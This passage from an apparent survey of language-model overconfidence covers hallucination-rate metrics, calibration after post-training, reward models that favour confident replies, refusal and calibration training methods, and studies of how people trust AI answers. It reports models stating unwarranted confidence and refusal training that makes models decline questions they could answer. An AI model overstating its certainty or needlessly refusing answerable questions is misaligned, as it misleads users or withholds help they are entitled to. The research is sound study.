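| 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 90% | 18% |

The model in the last row makes the fewest errors but has the highest rate when the denominator leaves out correct answers. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. It is a poor guide to how far to trust an answer the model has given. To judge that, a user needs the last column, where the model in the second row is the worst of the three.

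*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the denominator that leaves out correct answers. An automated system wrote the test's 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the replies as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

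The main result is a net score, the percentage of answers that are correct minus the percentage that are wrong, like the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that never answered would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original test in October 2026. It drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it and the two versions aren't directly comparable. For each model below, Artificial Analysis published the accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the net score, except for Gemini 4 Carbon, where it published the hallucination rate and the net score. The other figures are calculated from these and are approximate. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

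| Model and version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, original | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, original | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5, original | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
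| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, but the answers they gave were wrong about equally often. Haiku's rate was low because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. Declining is useful in a system that can search for the answer instead, but it doesn't make the answers Haiku gives any more reliable.

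On the original questions, the best net score rose from 4.8 at the launch in November 2025 to 33 in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for September show a best score of 44, for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the improvement seems to come from models knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 31 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, but only 7 points fewer incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 also had a higher hallucination rate, 73% compared with 49%, although it was the more reliable model by every other measure in the table.

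Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can now have high accuracy without guessing at most of the questions it can't answer. It leads v1.1 with a net score of 54. Its accuracy is about 9 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, but it made less than a quarter as many errors. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but Artificial Analysis doesn't list it among the top three net scores, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. In September, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question.

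Error rates published by developers need the same care. In 2025, OpenAI reported SimpleQA error rates of 76.8% for o4-mini and 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. These become 97% and 25% under the *AA-Omniscience* measure, but 79% and 57% as shares of the answers given, which is a much smaller improvement.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra originally gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that the company later changed the figure. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. That is a lot of variation for a rate of 4.2%. The choice of denominator could matter even more. If a model gets 80% of questions right and 4.2% wrong, its error rate is 4.2% of all questions but 21% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

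### Overconfidence about half-known subjects

A made-up name gives a model little to base an answer on, but a half-remembered fact may suggest a plausible one. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares confidence across models and conditions with different limitations, including smaller size, damaged memory, shortened reasoning and less precise storage of the weights. Partial or outdated memory produced substantially stronger overconfidence than complete ignorance did, and also stronger overconfidence than answering from supplied evidence.

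Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in overconfidence, depending on where their ability came from. The paper describes narrow ranges in which a model has lost much of its ability but little of its confidence. Deliberate damage to a model's memory may not have the same effects as ordinary gaps in training, so the result is only suggestive about everyday questions. But it fits a familiar error. If an official left office just after the training cutoff, the training data contains years of text with the old name and none with the new one, which gives the model strong grounds for confidence in the old name.

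Tests made up only of invented subjects could miss the questions on which overconfidence is worst. In the EHQ-3000 results, models scored lowest on questions about obscure facts, with an average overall score of 0.395 out of 1, compared with 0.679 on questions with missing context. That score combines restraint, avoidance of unhedged errors and calibration, so it isn't a direct measure of overconfidence.

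Familiarity with a wrong answer can also raise a model's confidence in it. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its link to the subject of the question by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They took confidence to be the average probability of the answer's tokens.

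In the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, about 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, depending on the subject. The pattern was clearest for basketball, where the model had the least knowledge. The model repeatedly gave a small number of well-known cities, and the typical wrong city appeared in 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the typical correct one. The pattern did not hold for films, where the typical wrong director appeared in 5 editions and the typical correct one in 21.

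The results on confidence are also uneven. In wrong answers about films and songs, all six models gave higher probabilities to names that Wikipedia mentions more often alongside the subject. The partial correlations, which control for the other measures of popularity, ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. Basketball showed almost no such relationship, probably because few articles mention both a player and a city. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the effect was no weaker at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The six models are older and mostly small, but the finding agrees with the earlier work on associated errors.

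Ni and colleagues then included popularity in their estimates of confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Including popularity improves the confidence estimate that a developer attaches to an answer, but it doesn't by itself make the model abstain more often.

Kale, in *Mirage of Mastery*, makes a related argument about memorised problems. He had four models write science, technology, engineering and medical tasks that they claimed they could do. He then changed the terms, numbers and language of the instructions, and asked the same models to solve each new version or call it infeasible. They called between 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of the new versions infeasible.

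Kale concludes that memorisation had inflated the models' confidence in the original tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Experts checked that the new tasks were still feasible, so a model that rejected one was being too cautious, and its claim about the original may have been right. The prompts for writing tasks also differed from the prompts for judging them. The results are better evidence that models judge their abilities inconsistently than that they overestimate them.

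### The certainty of the answers that remain

Counting correct answers, errors and abstentions doesn't measure overconfidence. A model that answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right has a hallucination rate of 100% by the *AA-Omniscience* definition, because it never abstained. The rate is the same whether the model states every answer flatly or marks each one as 70% certain, although only the flat answers are overconfident.

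Şenol and colleagues asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each reply, so they could measure calibration separately from restraint. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged more than any other model, but the confidence it stated in its unhedged answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.417. Claude 5 Sonnet answered more often and had an ECE of 0.143, the lowest of the 14 models. Across the models, the correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, with a margin of error that includes zero.

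GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest rate of restraint but the second-best ECE, at 0.369. Only about 12% of its unhedged answers were correct, so with that ECE, its average stated confidence in them was at most about 49%. The model gave these answers without hedging, yet when asked, it rated them on average as no more likely to be right than wrong.

Its predecessor, GPT-4o mini, abstained or hedged almost as often (27.5% of the time, against 28.0%) but had an ECE of 0.696. Counting abstentions would therefore miss nearly all of the improvement, which was in the percentages the models stated. Users see those percentages only if they ask for them.

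Stated confidence is not a useful measure when a model abstains. Şenol and colleagues told models to report 0 if they had given no answer, but the share of abstentions that followed this instruction ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%. Some models reported figures such as 95%, which may have been their confidence in the decision to abstain. The researchers therefore left abstentions out of their calibration score.

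A coarser approach is to have the model label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". Ni, Bi and colleagues did this with questions from Google searches in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024). They defined overconfidence as the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly but marked as certain, which was 37% for GPT-4. The choice of denominator matters here too, since the same errors made up 45% of the answers GPT-4 marked as certain and 72% of its wrong answers.

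A model can also score better on these labels by doubting nearly all its answers. When Ni and colleagues challenged the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, its overconfidence on their measure fell from 55% to 2%, and the share of labels that matched whether the answer was right rose from 43% to 69%. But the model marked 97% of its correct answers as uncertain. Because it was right on only 30% of the questions, labelling every answer "uncertain" would have matched 70% of the time.

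## How training creates and reduces overconfidence

Post-training usually makes a model's answers better but its confidence less accurate. The best-known early evidence is a pair of calibration curves in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). A calibration curve plots how often a model's answers are right at each level of confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model produces a straight diagonal line. The base model's token probabilities followed the diagonal closely, while the post-trained model's were much further from it. The curves compare the model only before and after post-training, so they can't show which part of the process made calibration worse.

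### Separating the training from the chat format

Post-training adjusts a model's weights and introduces a chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the effects of these two changes by running six open models on MMLU in three ways and reading the probability of each lettered option. The table averages the six models' results.

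| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The training accounts for about five-sixths of the increase in ECE, and the template accounts for the rest. The increase varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B.

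These scores cover all four options of each question, not just the one the model chose. The four probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and one option is always right, so their average can't be too high. The higher ECE probably means the probabilities became too extreme. A temperature adjustment largely fixed the same problem in Anthropic's RLHF model.

Post-training also worsened the calibration of stated percentages, but these, unlike the token probabilities, were already poorly calibrated in the base models. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each option in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 in the base models and 0.61 in the post-trained models with the chat template. The base models' poor score is unsurprising, since they don't reliably follow requests of this kind.

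### Reward models that favour high confidence

One likely cause of overconfidence is how replies are scored during RLHF. Developers train a separate "reward model" on pairs of replies to give the one people preferred a higher score. They then adjust the assistant to earn higher scores, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). If the reward model gives confident replies higher scores whether or not they are right, the assistant will learn to express confidence in everything.

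*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in the reward models it tested. It first compared two open models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, before and after training on human preferences. Each model answered commonsense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before training and concentrated near the top afterward.

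To test the reward models, the researchers took replies that people had preferred or rejected and added a random confidence rating to each. When two copies of a reply differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if people had rejected the reply. When the better of two replies had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the reward models scored the worse reply higher much more often than they did without ratings.

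Ordinary preference data seldom include numerical ratings, so this test alone doesn't show how much overconfidence the bias causes in practice. Leng and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing the reward model. They gave each reply a high and a low rating, then trained the reward model to favour the high rating on preferred replies and the low one on rejected replies. PPO with this model produced better calibration than PPO with the original, using the same prompts. Compared with ordinary PPO, the new model lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B on school maths problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

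A second remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. The software removes the confidence rating from a reply, scores what remains, and compares this score with a running average:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average score is 1. A reply that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A reply that scores 0.5 gets a reward of 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for replies that score above average.

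Leng and colleagues report that, across six sets of questions, both remedies lowered ECE and raised AUROC compared with ordinary PPO, while accuracy stayed similar or improved. The tests didn't measure refusals. Neither remedy needs an answer key, but as a result both train the model to match its confidence to the reward model's score for a reply instead of the reply's correctness. The adjusted reward also changes linearly with stated confidence, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% even when the reply's expected score is only slightly above average. The formula therefore doesn't reward an accurate percentage, although it does reward raising or lowering confidence according to the reply's score.

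### Greater confidence in the model's own turn

The chat template affects confidence in another way. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests post-trained models by placing an answer to a question in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asking the models whether the answer is right. On MMLU, they were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a scale from "very low" to "very high".

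If the models had been agreeing with the user, the difference would have gone the other way. The paper suggests that a model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it had good reason to choose that answer. However, the researchers filled in all four options one after another, so the model would not have chosen most of them. The effect therefore depended on where the text appeared, not on whether the model had produced it. A slight difference in wording may also explain part of the gap, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

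A developer can use this effect to reduce overconfidence by copying the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This lowered the average ECE on MMLU by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked. But three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will help on this test. Open questions give better evidence because the models judged answers they had written themselves. On MMLU questions asked without the options, copying the answer into a user message lowered average ECE by 0.06 for P(True), 0.15 for percentages and 0.18 for the scale in words.

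OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same effect on MMLU, with confidence gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures. The researchers tested the effect only in post-trained models, so it isn't clear whether post-training creates it.

### Fine-tuning on stated confidence

Developers can reduce overconfidence more directly by training a model on examples of accurate confidence. In an early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using GPT-3's measured accuracy as the target. Developers can set such targets by counting how often a model succeeds over repeated attempts, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK).

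In *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt each question several times, then trained it to state the share of correct attempts as its confidence. They varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels between attempts so that this share didn't depend on a single prompt. If the model was right in 61.5% of its attempts, the training example gave the correct answer followed by "My confidence is 61.5%". If every attempt was wrong, the example paired a wrong answer with 0% confidence, but the training ignored the text of the answer so that the model wouldn't learn the error.

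Han and colleagues tested two 13-billion-parameter models, each on two sets of questions. The trained models' stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8 to 19 percentage points, compared with 16 to 23 for the probability of the answer's first token. Training on random percentages gave an ECE of 23 to 28 points, so the improvement came from the training targets and not just from practice in stating a number. ChatGPT, which the researchers only prompted for its confidence, did better than the trained model on one of the four sets.

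The trained models were still overconfident on some questions. On a set of Chinese exam questions, one model was right only 49% of the time when it stated more than 65% confidence. On school maths problems, the other was right 46% of the time when it stated more than 55% confidence.

The choice of training examples can determine whether training a model to state its confidence works. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a confidence target from 5% to 95%. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right, which removed nearly all the low targets. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from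 57.2% to 49.6%.

In a follow-up outside the registered plan, the researcher put the missing questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The spread of the model's token probabilities scored 0.701, and a control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501. But the successful model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. These errors of 17 and 18 points were in opposite directions, so its average confidence was still close to its accuracy of 49.7%.

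Accuracy fell substantially from 57.2%, perhaps because the restored examples included wrong answers. Transfer to MMLU was weaker, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616. The paper also reports that MMLU accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, which is hard to believe after training on trivia. The two scores may not be comparable, because the trained model wrote its answers in a different format and the researcher used different software to read them.

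### Teaching refusal from the model's own signals

Developers can also train a model to abstain. A common approach uses an answer key to find the questions a model gets wrong, then trains the model to answer those questions with "I don't know". In *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) propose CoKE, a method that needs no answer key.

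CoKE first has a model answer a large set of trivia questions. It scores each answer by the probability of its least likely token, on the idea that one doubtful word can make the whole answer doubtful. It labels the lowest-scoring 10% of questions as unknown and the highest-scoring 20% as known, and ignores the rest. It then trains the model to admit ignorance on the unknown questions and keep its answers to the known ones.

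During training, the model gets each question in three forms: whether it knows the answer, what the answer is, and whether it is sure. An extra penalty discourages contradictions among its three responses. On trivia, this penalty raised the consistency score from 42% to 85% but barely changed how well the model separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. "Kept" is the share of the model's previously correct answers that stayed correct. "Removed" is the share of its previous errors that it replaced with an admission of ignorance or a correct answer. Both methods used only TriviaQA for training.

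| Questions | Accuracy before | CoKE: kept | CoKE: removed | Answer key: kept | Answer key: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 45.2% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| NQ (Google searches) | 16.6% | 56.0% | 84.2% | 45.5% | 87.6% |
| PopQA | 21.7% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

CoKE did worse than the answer-key method on trivia but kept more correct answers on the two unfamiliar sets, NQ and PopQA. Chen and colleagues averaged the two percentages for each method, and CoKE's average was higher on both sets. With a 13-billion-parameter model, CoKE's average was still higher on PopQA, but the methods were level on NQ.

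Out of 100 NQ questions, the model went from about 17 right and 83 wrong to roughly 9 right and 13 wrong, refusing the rest. It made far fewer errors but lost nearly half its correct answers, mostly, it seems, by refusing questions it could have answered correctly. More than half of the answers it still gave were wrong.

A simpler method did about as well as CoKE on one of three question sets. Chen and colleagues multiplied the token probabilities of each answer and rejected answers whose product fell below a cut-off, which they chose using labelled trivia questions. This method required no retraining of the 7-billion-parameter model and averaged 75.3% on TriviaQA, against 75.0% for CoKE, but it did worse than CoKE on the other two sets.

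Like other methods that rely on a model's own signals, CoKE can't catch errors such as the misprinted birthday, because it would label the question as known and train the model to keep giving its wrong answer.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach confidence and accuracy together. Reasoning models usually learn from the same right-or-wrong scoring that most benchmarks use, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence q, and earns

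reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards".

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, when it is right and −0.6², or −0.36, when it is wrong. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.36. Stating 95% would raise the reward slightly when the answer is right but lower it much more when the answer is wrong.

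| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average with correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8400 | −0.3600 | 0.3600 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 | 0.60 |

The same holds for any chance p of being right. The average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

For a fixed answer, p² doesn't change, so the model does best by stating exactly p, which makes (q − p)² zero. Exaggerating by 35 points makes the average worse by 0.35², or 0.1225, which is the difference between the two averages in the table.

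The formula also rewards the model for choosing its best answer. If the model reports its confidence accurately, it earns an average of p², which increases with p, its chance of being right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. A model with a 60% chance of being right would earn an average of −0.07 if it reported that confidence accurately, but 0 if it gave an answer certain to be wrong and reported 0% confidence.

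The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary correctness reward, and with a second model trained to judge the first model's answers. The last three columns are averages over six other tests covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

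| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) matched its error rate on HotpotQA (37%) and on the other tests (46%), and its AUROC on the other tests was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same results. The trained model's ECE on HotpotQA was still lower than the base model's, but only because it answered more questions correctly.

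RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. Much of the improvement in calibration carried over to other tests, but their average ECE was still high, at 0.21. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Results were less clear when Damani and colleagues trained on maths. RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths tests, but the second model had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. A version of RLCR first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis matched that AUROC, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

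In RLCR, the model is also instructed to write about its uncertainty before it states a confidence. The researchers tested whether this explained the improvement by giving the same instructions to the model trained on correctness alone. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without writing about its uncertainty, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

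A model gains nothing by refusing to answer under this method. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and scores at most 0, while a guess with accurate confidence scores at least 0 on average. Even when unsure, the model should therefore give its best guess with a suitably low confidence percentage, and let users or developers decide which answers are too doubtful to use.

### Rewarding abstention

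Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, use a similar penalty but also reward abstention. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions using five retrieved Wikipedia passages. They measure the model's internal confidence, c, as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The reward is 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −1 − 0.5c² for a wrong one.

The reward for abstaining on a question rises with the estimated probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. The software estimates this probability from the model's 32 replies to the question, counting only those that contain an answer. The reward is 0.44 if there are three wrong answers and no right ones, and −0.44 if there are three right answers and no wrong ones. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling questions as known or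 unknown.

The table shows what each trained model did with 100 questions on average, calculated from its published scores on NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. TruthRL, an earlier method, gives a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

| Method | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
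| Prompt only | 33 | 31 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 25 |
| Correctness reward | 54 | 46 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 42 | 20 | 37 | 38 | 23 | 39 |
| CalibraRL | 36 | 14 | 50 | 40 | 19 | 41 |

With Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL. With Llama, it gave about six fewer wrong answers but also about six fewer right ones, so it was more cautious but no better on a score that subtracts errors from correct answers. Zhang and colleagues don't measure needless refusals directly, but Llama gave 54 right answers when trained with the correctness reward and 36 when trained with CalibraRL, which suggests that the CalibraRL version abstained on many questions it could have got right.

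Training with CalibraRL lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of internal confidence by an average of 31% compared with the original models, counting only the questions a model chose to answer. On NQ, Llama's ECE fell from 0.318 to 0.193, but its accuracy on answered questions rose from 43% to 69%, so some or all of the better calibration could come from skipping hard questions. Removing the penalty for misplaced confidence lowered average accuracy on answered questions by only 1.3 percentage points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen.

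CalibraRL's penalty also works less directly than RLCR's. A model trained with RLCR can state different confidence percentages for the same answer and learn which gets a higher reward. In CalibraRL, an answer's text determines its token probabilities at any given point in training, so identical replies get the same reward. The method can therefore favour some answers over others, but it can't compare two levels of confidence in the same answer.

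The learned caution transferred unevenly to other question sets. After training on trivia, Llama gave 9.7 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions on NQ, but slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. Models trained on NQ or HotpotQA gave more right answers than wrong ones on both of the sets they weren't trained on.

### Evidence from frontier models

Apart from the early work on GPT-3, all the retraining experiments with detailed results used models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, and most tested short factual questions or maths. Small open models are convenient because anyone can retrain them and compare them with their base versions. Larger models might respond differently to retraining. They can answer more questions correctly, so refusal training might lead them to withhold fewer correct answers. Their errors may also be more consistent, which would make methods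 based on their own signals less useful.

There is much less evidence about how training affects confidence in frontier models. The GPT-4 curves compare a leading model before and after post-training, but they date from 2023. The GPT-5.2 experiment shows that a recent commercial model still has more confidence in text from its own turn, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* acknowledges that the size of the effect could differ in other closed models, whose developers may use different post-training methods.

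Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in ConfidenceBench, so post-training doesn't have to leave stated confidence too high. The result can't show whether Anthropic used a calibration reward, trained on examples of accurate confidence, or got the improvement as a side effect of other changes. Calibration curves for each stage of training, like the two that OpenAI published for GPT-4, would help show which.

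## What confident answers do to the people who read them

A confident error does harm only if someone believes it. Most people can judge an assistant's answer only by its wording, and assistants rarely hedge unless asked. Researchers have tested how readily people believe such errors by giving them a model's answers on subjects they know little about and comparing how much they trust the answers with how accurate the answers are.

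### Readers' trust and the model's internal confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence by the probability of the chosen letter on MMLU and by P(True) on trivia, but didn't show participants these figures.

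In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table compares how well the models' confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

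The readers did only slightly better than chance. Their estimates had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the models' own confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models. For GPT-3.5's answers, the readers' ECE was about 0.29 whether they rated their own knowledge of a topic high or low.

Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the models' range of confidence fairly evenly, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why the readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

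### Longer explanations and hedged wording

In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in certainty and length. Each began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and the certainty phrase.

Readers trusted an answer more when its wording was more certain. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that if the people who compare replies for RLHF also prefer longer explanations, training could make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

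The researchers spread the wording styles evenly over the questions, so the wording in this experiment had no connection to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matched wording, they later selected only the ratings where wording and confidence happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. For all three models, readers had lower calibration error with these explanations than with the default ones, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

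This is good evidence that readers can use hedges that track accuracy. But no participant used a system whose hedges consistently tracked accuracy, which meant nobody could learn over time to rely on them or ignore them.

Better judgments of the model didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice tests, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Their accuracy was no better with matched wording. They could tell from a hedge that an answer might be wrong, but most didn't know enough to find a better one. Someone who can look up the answer might benefit more.

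### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A model's answer can also affect whether people answer a question at all. In a July 2026 preprint, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

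The researchers chose the questions to make their model, Step 3.5 Flash, fail, and it got them wrong almost every time. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were often right on all but the hardest question. The results therefore don't measure how often assistants are wrong in ordinary use.

In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers ran a replication with saved wrong answers, in which the rates were 44% and 3%.

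Three further experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder. In Study 4, the model's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Alone: right | Alone: wrong | Alone: declined | With AI: right | With AI: wrong | With AI: declined |
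|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 28 | 55 | 17 | 10 | 89 | 1 |
| Study 2, money | 33 | 46 | 21 | 17 | 81 | 2 |
| Study 3, no money | 28 | 40 | 32 | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| Study 3, money | 27 | 32 | 41 | 16 | 76 | 8 |
| Study 4, no money | 27 | 38 | 35 | 7 | 92 | 1 |
| Study 4, money | 27 | 34 | 39 | 14 | 79 | 7 |

People with access to the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers for its wrong ones. When money was at stake, they consulted the model a little less and were more accurate, but they still declined far fewer questions than people working alone. In Study 3, the payment rule works out to an average loss of about 3 cents for people working alone and 36 cents for people with the model.

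Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in Study 2. Without money at stake, people working alone rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, close to the 28% of questions they got right. People with the model averaged 75.9 but got only 10% right, which makes them overconfident by about 66 points. These averages include ratings for questions that people declined, and it is less clear what those ratings mean.

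According to the preprint, this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had little way of knowing that. A chatbot is often worth consulting about a film, and with no money at stake, a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The experiments show that people failed to notice the model's errors, but they don't show that consulting it was unreasonable.

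It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to AI. Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. That comparison relies on earlier research, and no group in these experiments got the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine.

### Confidence inferred from speed and competence

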